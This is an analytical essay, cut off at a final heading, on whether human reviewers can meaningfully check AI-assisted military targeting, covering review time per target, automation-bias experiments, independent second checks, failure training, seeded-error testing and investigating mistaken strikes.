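US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. That averages one every 86 seconds. Ten reviewers who split 1,000 targets and worked all 24 hours without a break would have 14.4 minutes for each, perhaps enough to open the imagery and look up a record or two. Nobody can staff a review that way, so the table starts from the same ten people and adds ordinary requirements one at a time.

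| Arrangement | Time per target |
|---|---|
| Ten people work 24 hours without a break | 14.4 minutes |
| Each works one eight-hour shift | 4.8 minutes |
| Breaks and handovers take an hour of each shift | 4.2 minutes |
| Two of the ten are lawyers, who review every target separately | 3.4 minutes for an analyst, 50 seconds for a lawyer |
| A second analyst must also check and sign | 1.7 minutes for each analyst, 50 seconds for a lawyer |

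These staffing figures are invented, and the real ones could be much better. Targets prepared before the war also need less work on the day of a strike, though somebody still has to check that the records are current. The opening pace also did not last. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that gives a figure of 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of one every 173 seconds.

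In another respect, the table's figures are too high, because they count only the targets that reviewers approve. If reviewers reject one candidate for every one they approve, they have to examine 2,000 candidates, and every figure in the table halves. A commander who plans staffing around the expected number of strikes therefore leaves no time to examine the candidates that reviewers reject.

The same arithmetic shows how many staff a proper check would need. If two analysts each spend 15 minutes on a target and a lawyer spends 10, each target takes 40 minutes of staff time. A thousand targets would then take 667 hours, or about 95 people working seven hours each.

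Even that number assumes that targets arrive evenly. In a standard model of one reviewer with random arrivals and random checking times, the average number of targets waiting is

ρ² / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. At 80 per cent busy, about three targets are waiting on average, and at 95 per cent, 18. A reviewer with 18 targets waiting has an obvious reason to hurry. Some idle time is therefore part of the cost of careful checking, even though it looks like waste on a staffing chart.

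### How workload and hurry change reliance

High workload (too much to do at once) and time pressure (too little time for one task) usually occur together in a targeting cell, but the evidence for their effects differs.

In a classic 1993 study of workload, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulation. Those who also had to steer and manage fuel missed many of the automation's failures, while those who only watched the display caught far more. This suggests that a reviewer should not also be answering radio calls and updating the map.

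David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, reviewing the research in 2017, found that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, if checking the machine's answer is complicated. If a reviewer has to log in to another system to see contrary evidence, the design of the workplace creates much of the workload. Putting that evidence on the same screen as the machine's answer may therefore help as much as giving the reviewer more time.

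The recent evidence on time pressure comes mostly from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), 28 experts made estimates from tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. With the advice, they corrected 29 wrong judgements and abandoned 38 right ones, although their estimates improved on average. When experts followed harmful advice, they moved their estimates 58 per cent of the way to the AI's without time pressure and 65 per cent under time pressure.

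Time pressure had no statistically significant effect on the experts' accuracy (p = 0.19) or on how much the AI helped (p = 0.46). With only 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), found that time pressure significantly increased dependence on the advice and that hurried experts paid less attention to whether the advice agreed with their own first estimate. That reduces confirmation bias, but it also makes experts less responsive to disagreement, which is often the only sign that either the advice or their estimate is wrong.

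*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), from the same line of research, again found greater reliance on the AI under time pressure. However, time pressure seemed to harm experts' performance less when they had the AI's help than when they worked alone, and the paper concludes that automation bias was probably not the main bias involved.

So people rely more on a machine when they are short of time. This may be a sensible way to cope with a short deadline if most of the machine's answers are right, but where targets are rare and most cues are false, it leads them to approve more wrong targets. Like the approval experiments, these studies can't detect omission errors.

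### Whether the second check is independent

The usual way to catch a reviewer's errors is to add a second reviewer. Suppose the first wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad targets, or 20 out of 400. If the second is equally good and makes independent errors, he or she passes 5 per cent of those 20, which is one target, or 0.25 per cent of the 400.

Now suppose the second reviewer sees the first approval, takes it as reassurance and passes 60 per cent of the first reviewer's errors. Twelve bad targets get through, or 3 per cent. The paperwork is identical in both cases, with two signatures on every target, but the number of mistakes is twelve times as high. In general,

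P(both pass) = P(first passes) × P(second passes, given that the first passed)

Multiplying 5 per cent by 5 per cent assumes that the last term is still 5 per cent. To measure that term, a unit needs targets it knows are wrong, such as seeded errors.

A dependent second check can do harm because it takes time from the first. Suppose that halving the time for each check raises the share of bad targets a reviewer approves from 5 to 10 per cent. Two independent reviewers working at that pace would let through only 1 per cent. But if the second reviewer approves 60 per cent of the bad targets that the first approved, 6 per cent get through, more than the 5 per cent that one reviewer would let through at the original pace.

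#### Two people

Research on inspection supports hiding the first result from the second inspector. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes earlier experiments in which people checked items after a colleague had inspected them, while also doing other tasks of their own. Those who could see a highly reliable colleague's result put in less effort than people working alone, but those who could not see it did not reduce their effort. In the paper's own experiments with simulated mammograms, people in blinded pairs maintained their effort and detection rate.

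In the earlier experiments, pairs did better than one person even when the second inspector put in less effort. A visible signature therefore has some value, but less than it appears to. The same is true in the targeting example, where 3 per cent is still better than 5.

Hiding the first reviewer's approval from the second removes only the social reason for agreeing. If a tarpaulin makes a water tanker look like a launcher, it may fool two reviewers who have never met. Their errors become more independent if one examines the image and the other examines the site's history.

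Independent checks also cause some real targets to be rejected. If each of two independent reviewers wrongly rejects 10 per cent of real targets and both must approve, only 81 per cent are approved. Rejecting real targets can put friendly troops at risk when the enemy is armed, so a unit needs a quick way to seek more evidence when its reviewers disagree, rather than a rule that somebody must overrule the refusal.

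#### Two algorithms and one database

Two algorithms can agree because they read the same wrong record. Suppose each passes 5 per cent of bad targets, and four-fifths of those errors come from outdated entries in a shared database, while the rest are independent. Requiring both to agree removes nearly all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so the rate falls only to about 4 per cent. Adding more algorithms that use the same database would not bring it below 4 per cent.

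In a system that fuses many feeds, a reviewer may not be able to tell how many separate observations lie behind a recommendation. An intercepted call can lead to a database entry, the entry to a place on a list, and the list to a coloured box on the map. These look like three sources, but they all come from one call that one person listened to. To make this clear, the screen would have to show where each item came from and when somebody last observed it.

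The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, a July 2026 bill, would require commanders for five years to verify targets with a secondary source "not exclusively generated" by AI. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that missile defence would be exempt. The requirement is sensible but does not guarantee that the secondary source is independent of the AI's evidence. An old record that a person typed in would seem to qualify, even if the AI had based its recommendation on that record.

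#### A second sensor pointed by the first

A second sensor at least collects new data. In the earlier example of 50 targets among 10,000 objects, one cue raised the chance that an object was a target to 18 per cent. If a second sensor were equally good and made unrelated errors, its agreement would raise the chance to 91 per cent. If it confirmed 90 per cent of the true cues but also 60 per cent of the false ones, its agreement would raise the chance to only 25 per cent.

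Sensors of different kinds are more likely to make unrelated errors. A heated decoy might fool two infrared cameras but not a radar. But the first sensor's coordinates determine where the second is pointed. If they are 30 metres off, the second may capture a clear image of the wrong truck.

### Slowing the reviewer down

Procedures can also make a single reviewer's judgement more independent of the machine, but they all take time. At 1,000 targets a day, each extra minute per target adds about 17 hours of work a day, enough to require between two and three more people.

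#### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the system's has the most direct experimental support. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared online participants who saw an AI's answer before making their own judgement with participants who saw it afterwards. Those who judged first followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers, with and without time pressure, but took longer.

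People who made an early judgement were not more accurate overall. If they accepted fewer wrong answers, they must have made more mistakes of another kind, presumably by rejecting right answers. That may be a good exchange in target approval, where accepting a wrong recommendation can kill civilians, though it would be disappointing in an office tool. An arrangement that mixed the two orders had the lowest accuracy under time pressure, so asking for an early judgement only occasionally to save time may not work.

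In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that designs that forced people to think before they got the AI's help reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An army that chooses its review software by user satisfaction could easily reject the safer version.

With sensor cueing, a unit can apply this remedy only in part. Software can hide the label, but the reviewer still knows that something at that location triggered the cue. Even so, the reviewer could write down "truck, covered load, two people nearby" before seeing the label "launcher".

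#### Opening the raw imagery

Requiring reviewers to open the raw imagery addresses the most basic failure, in which nobody looks at it, but reviewers can open a file without examining it. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey discuss what they call looking without seeing, in which some participants in experiments called up all the information that contradicted an automated aid and followed the aid anyway.

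The software's log would record those people as having done everything right. It might be better to ask for information that only the wider image contains, such as the number of people within a given distance of the object, because this directs the eye away from the box. The idea is plausible but untested, and it takes a minute or more per target.

#### Stating what would disprove the target

Before approving a target, a reviewer can also write down what evidence would show that it is wrong, and then look for that evidence. For a suspected command post, this might be children arriving each morning. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found in 1984 that asking people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias in how they judged evidence, and worked better than telling them to be fair.

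Results with intelligence analysts are less encouraging. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to work with or without a formal method for testing competing hypotheses against evidence. Those who used the method skipped some steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent. A short, specific question is probably safer than an elaborate form, though after a few hundred targets people may paste the same answer into either.

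### Accountability and two-person crews

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) tested the effect of personal accountability on students in a flight simulation. Those who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had also proposed accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, after work with two groups of participants.

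What people are accountable for therefore matters. For example, a reviewer who has to explain every delay but never an approval is accountable for speed.

The effect did not appear in professionals. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that making pilots accountable did not improve their performance in a simulator. Afterwards, the researchers found that pilots who felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This is weak support for making people accountable, because conscientious pilots may both feel responsible and check more. Professional pilots may also already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little, and the same could be true of officers who approve strikes.

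The Senate and House bills would both make named people responsible, but at different levels. The U.S. Senate bill defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon system, who may be far from the screen. Making that officer answerable for a wrong strike could lead them to provide more reviewers, but it won't by itself make an analyst open another image. Accountability can also give reviewers a reason to hide doubts and near misses if they expect blame for checks they had no time to make.

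In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at resisting automation bias. Crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. In a 2001 study, the same group found similar results with professional pilots.

This seems to contradict the inspection experiments, in which pairs beat single inspectors. The results probably differ because crew members sit together in front of the same automated display and can each assume that the other is checking, whereas the inspectors worked one after the other and each had to produce a result. A second person on a cueing display would probably help more by doing a different job, like the tank commander who keeps scanning while the gunner deals with a target.

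### Random looks and daily limits

All of these checks begin with a target the machine has already suggested. To learn what the machine misses, a unit can also sample unflagged places. A computer should choose these places at random, because people tend to choose ones that already look suspicious.

In the earlier example, software scanned 1,000 places and left 950 unflagged. Suppose analysts examine 100 of those at random and find no missed objects. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, there could still be as many as 26 missed objects among the 950. At two minutes per place, the check takes a little over three hours, which is a fairly light workload if the imagery already exists. The burden is much greater if a camera has to leave a cued object to collect it.

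Checking a random sample from across a wide area shows how well the detector performs, but it does little to protect people beside a particular target. To protect them, a unit needs to search the surroundings of each target separately before approving it. None of the experiments described here tested whether either check keeps reviewers alert to people the detector did not cue.

A daily limit on targets is the only remedy that directly addresses the time budget. The ten people in the table have 70 working hours a day between them. If each target takes 40 minutes of staff time, they can examine 105 a day, including those they reject. The limit should depend on how many reviewers are on duty, because a fixed limit becomes too high when people are ill.

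There is no experimental evidence on such limits. Their main drawback is that a launcher left until tomorrow may fire tonight. A unit would need an exception for immediate threats, and commanders under pressure would be tempted to call more and more targets immediate. Staff could also get round the limit by entering six buildings as one target. They also need something to examine in the extra time. Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked, but they no longer had the picture to check and still deferred to the robot.

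### The argument over tempo

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), that covered the speed of AI-assisted targeting. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon.

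Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* argues that the faster the connected systems run, the harder it is for people to notice an error and correct it before it reaches the next stage. The time budget supports this argument. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that protection of civilians could gradually weaken as states accept less human judgement and treat probabilities as if they were legal assessments. This claim is harder to test, because testing it requires records of how much evidence commanders required before and after they adopted the software.

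Software can also save time by taking over the tedious work of matching reports and coordinates, which tires analysts before they reach the difficult questions. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that requiring human control everywhere can add to the load on people already under stress. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles it more safely.

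The comparison works for well-defined tasks with quick feedback. A catapult launch succeeds or fails within seconds, and the Navy has seen many of them. An army may never learn that it attacked the wrong house, so it can't gather similar evidence that the machine performs better without a person.

Speed can also protect people directly. The Washington Institute quotes the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, who credits AI with getting threat information to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. The same kind of link could carry a warning that a bus has stopped beside a target. Suppose civilians pass a site at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that some arrive between the last look and the strike is 22 per cent if the gap is half an hour, but below 2 per cent if it is two minutes. This benefit requires software that looks for civilians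 and somebody with the authority to call off the strike, and there is little evidence that current systems provide it.

Delivering information faster and allowing less time for judgement are therefore separate changes, although both shorten the same process. A commander could accept the faster warnings and keep the 15-minute check. Much of the public argument treats the two changes as one. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress that the time needed to synchronise targeting in US Central Command's area had fallen from weeks to hours. That figure doesn't show whether people spent more or less time checking each target than before.

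Whether analysts become less tired depends on how commanders use the hours saved. If software cuts the preparation of a target from 20 minutes to five and the number of targets then rises fourfold, analysts work as long as before and make four times as many decisions. Stanley also reported a fourfold increase in users and an eightfold increase in daily AI data consumption, so average consumption per user has doubled. That increase doesn't suggest a lighter workload, although some of the data may be supply records or automatic processing that nobody has to read.

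## Training operators and testing whether they catch errors

A reviewer with enough time and a clear picture can still accept a wrong recommendation, and armed forces usually hope that training will prevent this. In experiments since the 1990s, training has reduced some kinds of error and left others as common as before. A unit therefore has to test whether its own operators catch errors, including kinds their training never covered.

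### Warnings and orders to verify

The cheapest training is a briefing. Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared different briefings in the same experiment that compared crews with individuals. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs, while an automated monitor announced events and told them how to respond. The monitor failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right.

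One group was told they could check the monitor against the instruments, and a second was told they must. A third group was also told they must, and was given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the monitor's six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the monitor's instructions had no effect.

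Explaining the bias worked better than ordering people to check, but students who heard the explanation still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. No briefing reduced the number of unannounced events students missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Crews did no better than individuals, but the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so this result is weak evidence about how much a second person with nothing else to do would help.

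Ignorance of the machine's limits doesn't seem to be the main problem, because people who know that a machine sometimes fails still don't know when to stop what they are doing and check it. In another experiment in Skitka's report, students thought the monitor announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, yet they still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce.

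### Letting trainees meet a failure

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. The researchers recorded which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis, and those who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more.

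When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, about one participant in five accepted it, and these tended to be the people who checked least. With only about five errors, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between the two kinds of training. It is good evidence that experiencing the aid's failures makes people check more, but only indirect evidence that it stops them from following wrong advice.

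Another limit of this training was that people who had met wrong diagnoses did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, therefore tested training in which the aid missed faults, using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. For about half of their 23 trainees, the aid missed two of the ten training faults. The rest trained with an aid that caught all ten. Both groups were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

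In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of those who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had met such failures in training. Three faults later, the aid missed another. The warned group had by then experienced a real failure, and only 22 per cent of them missed this one, compared with 18 per cent of the trained group.

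The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Learning to watch for missed faults had not taught participants to question a diagnosis. In a separate experiment with 45 people, those who had trained with missed faults were also very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis a week later.

A targeting crew that practises with missing boxes may therefore get better at searching unmarked ground but still be ready to accept a water tanker labelled as a rocket launcher. Training needs to include wrong cues, missing cues and wrong labels, and probably outdated database records, because those look nothing like an image detector's mistakes.

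#### Whether exposure prevents wrong approvals

The best evidence that training can help operators catch errors comes from *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. They told 88 engineering students to check every diagnosis an aid gave them. The aid then gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had already seen one followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

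A fall from 20 to 5 per cent would be a large benefit from one bad experience. But the comparison is based on 11 errors, and a study would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size. Although the benefit is probably real, its size is uncertain.

Of the 11 people who made the error, six had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other five had opened all of them, but four could not correctly recall what the readings had shown when the researchers stopped the simulation and asked. This is the "looking without seeing" that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss. In a related experiment, people who caught a wrong diagnosis spent noticeably longer on the readings that contradicted it, while those who missed it did not slow down.

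A warning gives trainees a general fact that they must remember at the right moment, while busy. Experiencing a failure shows them what one particular error looks like and lets them discover that their usual check did not catch it. It also changes how much they trust the machine. Among Reichenbach's participants, one early failure cut trust sharply, and after two hours of mostly correct operation, trust was still lower than in the group that had seen no failure.

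### Months without a visible error

Trust partly recovered in those two hours, but checking stayed high. People who had experienced the early failure opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others. That is encouraging, but an analyst may use the same software for a year, and none of these experiments followed people for that long.

The effect will probably fade. Reichenbach and colleagues describe a loop in which correct advice raises trust, people check less, nothing bad happens, and they check less still. This is partly rational. After 60 right answers in a row, a person can reasonably infer that the machine is wrong less than about 5 per cent of the time in those conditions. The mistake is to be equally confident in snow, or in a district where the detector has never been used.

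Targeting makes the loop worse, because a wrong approval that nobody investigates looks to the analyst like one more success for the machine.

Operators may need more practice with failures as their software becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a machine whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. People who use a detector that fails once a month get little practice at noticing its failures.

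#### Losing the skill to disagree

Checking also takes skill. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that when a person has to take over from automation, something unusual has usually gone wrong, so that person needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. But the only analyst in a position to overrule a wrong label may not have identified a vehicle without help for a year.

The evidence on how fast such skills fade is mixed. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, retested people on a life-support simulation after eight months without practice and did not find the general decline they had expected. In another experiment, people whose aid both diagnosed and repaired faults did not improve at manual repair, while people who did the repairs themselves did. Skill at diagnosis held up in both groups. The skills most at risk may be those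 the machine takes over completely, which for an image analyst would include searching a scene from scratch.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's staff school, worry about a different skill, practical judgement. They argue from Aristotle that officers learn judgement by exercising it, so repeatedly deferring to software will weaken it even if the software is accurate. They want training with AI to include training against overreliance. They offer no data, and the life-support experiments cannot settle the point, because repairing an oxygen valve doesn't require deciding how much harm to civilians is acceptable. Regular sessions without the software would exercise both kinds of skill.

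### What recent military trials leave open

Recent military research has not directly tested failure training. Defense One (2026) wrote that West Point's AI teaching "seemed to work", but nobody had randomly assigned the cadets to receive it. The Israeli and Australian experiments varied what the machine showed people but did not vary their training.

In July 2025, the US Air Force ran a two-week experiment in Las Vegas on combining operators' judgement with the speed of AI. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports mixed results. Hallucinations are plausible but false outputs, so a trial like this is a good opportunity to test whether operators notice them. To do that, testers have to know which outputs were false and record what each operator did with them. A good final plan doesn't show that operators catch errors, because the AI may have given them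 no false outputs to catch.

### Setting up a test

A test starts with a written statement of the conditions in which the unit will use the system: the terrain and weather, the sensors, how rare real targets are, how many cues arrive in an hour, and what else the operator has to do. It should also describe how the system works for its users. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, as reproduced by Schneier, trust in military AI varied with the person, the perceived stakes and the information on the screen. A good result on a quiet afternoon with one version of the display may not hold at a busier time or with a different version.

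Disagreeing with the system also has to take as much effort in the test as it does in the unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels and were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If refusing a target takes ten minutes of paperwork in the unit but one click in the test, the test will overstate how well operators catch errors.

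#### People alone, the machine alone, and both together

Skitka's NASA report shows why a unit needs all three measurements. In the study, 80 students responded to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated monitor and half did not.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Students alone, events handled correctly out of 100 | 84 |
| Monitor alone, events handled correctly out of 100 | 88 |
| Students with the monitor, events handled correctly out of 100 | 89 |
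| Students alone, missed events among the six the monitor did not announce | 0.18 |
| Students with the monitor, missed events among the same six | 2.44 |

The monitor helped on average, which is what a buyer would conclude from comparing only the first and third rows. But the students added almost nothing to the monitor's performance, even though their accurate gauges would have let them correct all its errors. They also missed over 13 times as many of the unannounced events as students who had no monitor. Without the unaided group for comparison, a tester could not tell whether those events were simply hard to notice.

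In a targeting test, an operator should not see the same scene twice, because they may remember what was in it. Testers can instead show each scene with cues to some operators and without cues to others, choosing at random who sees which version.

#### Planting the errors

A seeded error is a wrong or missing cue that testers deliberately include to see whether the operator catches it. Most cues should come from the system's normal output, with seeded errors added at a low rate. Where real targets are so rare that most cues are already false, testers may not need to add wrong cues, as long as they know which existing cues are wrong.

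As in a trial of displays, the scenes also need to include civilians and friendly forces that the software does not flag, some of them close to a cued object.

| What the scene contains | Right response | Error to record |
|---|---|---|
| A correct cue | Accept it | Wrongly rejected cue |
| A cue on something that is not a target | Reject it | Commission error |
| A real object with the wrong label, such as a friendly vehicle marked hostile | Correct the label | Commission error |
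| A target without a cue | Report it | Omission error |
| Civilians or friendly forces without a cue | Report them and stop the approval | Omission error, counted separately |

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests that use realistic samples of work, suggests testing whether people can tell which decisions are theirs, however confidently the AI offers to make them. A test could also include a sound recommendation that the analyst has no authority to approve, to see whether the analyst passes it to the commander or lawyer who does.

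### Scoring each error separately

A single accuracy score does not show whether an operator catches wrong cues. If 50 of 1,000 cues are wrong, an operator who accepts them all scores 95 per cent without catching any errors. Rejecting every cue would catch all 50, but it would make the operator useless to the unit and could leave friendly troops exposed to a real threat.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calls for scoring the errors people catch together with the correct output they leave alone. The paper cites an experiment in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. A score based only on cases where the advice was right would have counted this as an improvement.

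Training can also reduce wrong approvals while making operators worse at judging cues. Suppose that before a course, operators accept 95 per cent of right cues and 9 per cent of wrong ones, and afterwards they accept 80 per cent of right cues and 4 per cent of wrong ones. Wrong approvals have fallen by more than half, but mainly because operators have become stricter. Their ability to tell right cues from wrong ones, measured as sensitivity (d′), has dropped somewhat, from 3.0 to 2.6. A commander might still accept that trade-off to protect civilians, but should know about it.

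Testers also have to separate errors that the machine caused from errors that people would have made without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* discusses a strict measure that counts only cases where someone's first judgement was right and wrong advice overturned it. This works if people answer before they see the advice. If the system normally shows its answer first, asking people to judge beforehand would change the behaviour being tested, so it is better to compare them with a separate group working unaided.

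### How many seeded errors are enough

Small tests can't support the claims people usually want to make from them. Suppose trained operators accept 4 per cent of wrong cues and untrained operators 9 per cent, roughly the headline rates for West Point cadets and civilians. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a unit would need about 380 wrong-cue trials in each group, assuming the trials are independent. Correct cues don't count towards the 380, so the rarer wrong cues are, the more trials each group needs in total.

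| Share of cues that are wrong | Cues needed in each group | Working time at 30 seconds per cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1,900 | 16 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 7,600 | 63 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 38,000 | 317 hours |

Operators who catch all 60 seeded errors in a test could still have a true failure rate of almost 5 per cent. Operators who miss 5 per cent of errors have a 0.95⁶⁰ chance of catching all 60, which is just under 5 per cent, the usual threshold for ruling a rate out. Dividing three by the number of seeded errors gives roughly the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect score, so showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 seeded errors without a miss. With only 20, operators who miss 5 per cent of errors would get a perfect score more than a third of the time.

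#### Why one person's trials count for less

Nineteen operators who each face 20 wrong cues provide 380 trials, but those trials aren't independent. A careless operator may miss most of the 20 and a careful one none, so the later trials largely repeat what the earlier ones revealed about that person. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of trials per person and r measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for no more alike than different people's results to 1 for identical. If r is 0.2, the multiplier for 20 trials each is 4.8. The 380 trials are then worth only about 79 independent ones, and a proper comparison needs about 91 people in each group instead of 19. Many trials with one operator are still useful for deciding whether that operator needs more training. They just say little about everyone else.

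People's behavior also changes during the test. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, most of the trainees who missed the first silent failure caught the second, so an average of the two would have described neither their first reaction nor their later vigilance. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, avoided this problem by comparing wrong advice and missing advice at the first failure after a period in which the automation had worked correctly. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did.

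Each person has only one such first reaction, and it is the one that matters most in a unit whose software rarely fails. Testers should report it separately from the later trials, even though the sample will be small.

#### Testing again after routine use

A test at the end of a course measures operators at their most alert. The unit should repeat it after several months of routine work, with new scenes of similar difficulty. But the first test also serves as failure training, because operators encounter seeded errors and learn from them. If the same people take a test every three months and keep doing well, the tests may be keeping them alert. To find out how quickly training fades on its own, a unit can randomly choose some operators to wait six or nine months before their next test. If their results are much worse, the unit needs to hold refresher sessions at shorter intervals than that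 wait.

### Keeping the test realistic and safe

Operators learn to recognise tests. A seeded vehicle may have slightly sharper edges than the rest of the image, or errors may always appear on the day an inspector visits. Real errors from the unit's own detector make the best test material because they look like the errors operators will meet. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) similarly used misses that a detector could plausibly make in railway scenes. One of its experiments, with 33 participants, combined these misses with false alarms in the same sequences. A tester can also ask operators afterwards which items they thought were planted. If they guess much better than chance, their test score partly measures their ability to spot tests.

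Even a perfectly disguised test makes errors more common than they are at work. If one cue in five is wrong during the test and one in a hundred is wrong at work, operators will soon check harder than they normally do, and the result will be close to their best performance. Spreading a few seeded errors across many ordinary exercises over several months would be more realistic than putting them all in one day, but it takes longer to produce a result.

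Planting errors in live operations might make the test more realistic, but it is more dangerous in targeting than in airport security. Airport screening software projects pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then shows a message that the weapon was not there. If the screener misses the weapon, no one is harmed. In a targeting system, a false target that the reviewer misses may reach a firing unit over the same links as a real one. Someone would have to withdraw it in time, or a strike could kill whoever is at the false location. A planted record might also stay in a database, where other software could later treat it as confirmation. Hiding a real cue is no safer, since it could leave troops unaware of a threat.

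Seeding therefore belongs in exercises and replayed data, on equipment with no connection to weapons or live databases. Replay is cheap enough to provide hundreds of trials, if someone has established what each recorded scene contained. But it shows only what the camera recorded, so an operator cannot ignore the cue and look at the next field instead. Testing whether operators would do so requires a field exercise or a simulator in which they control the camera, with actors or simulated figures playing the people no cue points to.

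## Investigating a wrong engagement: the Patriot and USS Vincennes cases

After a real mistaken attack, an investigator has one case to work from instead of hundreds of test trials, and no unaided group for comparison. The fact that a person agreed with a machine does not by itself show that automation bias contributed. Four questions help to decide whether it did.

| Question | What a "no" means | How hindsight distorts the answer |
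|---|---|---|
| Was the machine's output wrong, or was it silent when it should have warned? | The crew did not follow a wrong output or miss a warning they should have had. If they ignored a right output, the cause may be algorithm aversion or inattention. | An output that fitted the data at the time looks like an obvious blunder. |
| Was contrary evidence available to the operator? | The operator was misled, and the fault lies in the sensors, software or records. | The investigator already knows which of many readings mattered. |
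| Did the operator have the time and authority to use it? | The fault lies mainly with whoever set the pace or the rules. | Seconds seem longer to someone who studies them for weeks. |
| Would the decision probably have differed without the machine? | Bias may have been present, but it did not cause this attack. | The right decision seems to be the one anybody else would have made. |

The second question follows from the definition of automation bias. The third is based on *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, in which Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload from automation bias. They call the bias weak if the operator never consulted the contrary evidence and strong if the operator knew about it and followed the machine anyway.

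Even if the answer to all four questions is yes, the operator showed automation bias only if they gave the machine more weight than its accuracy justified. That is hard to judge if nobody had told the operator how often the machine was wrong.

The fourth question is whether the wrong label caused the attack, and the answer is a probability. Suppose 80 in 100 crews would fire with the label on the screen and 20 in 100 would fire without it. The label then accounts for 60 of the 80 attacks, so there is a 75 per cent chance that it caused any one of them. Investigators could estimate such figures by mixing the recorded data with recordings of real threats and replaying them to crews who don't know the outcome. This would also limit hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable it was.

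### The Tornado

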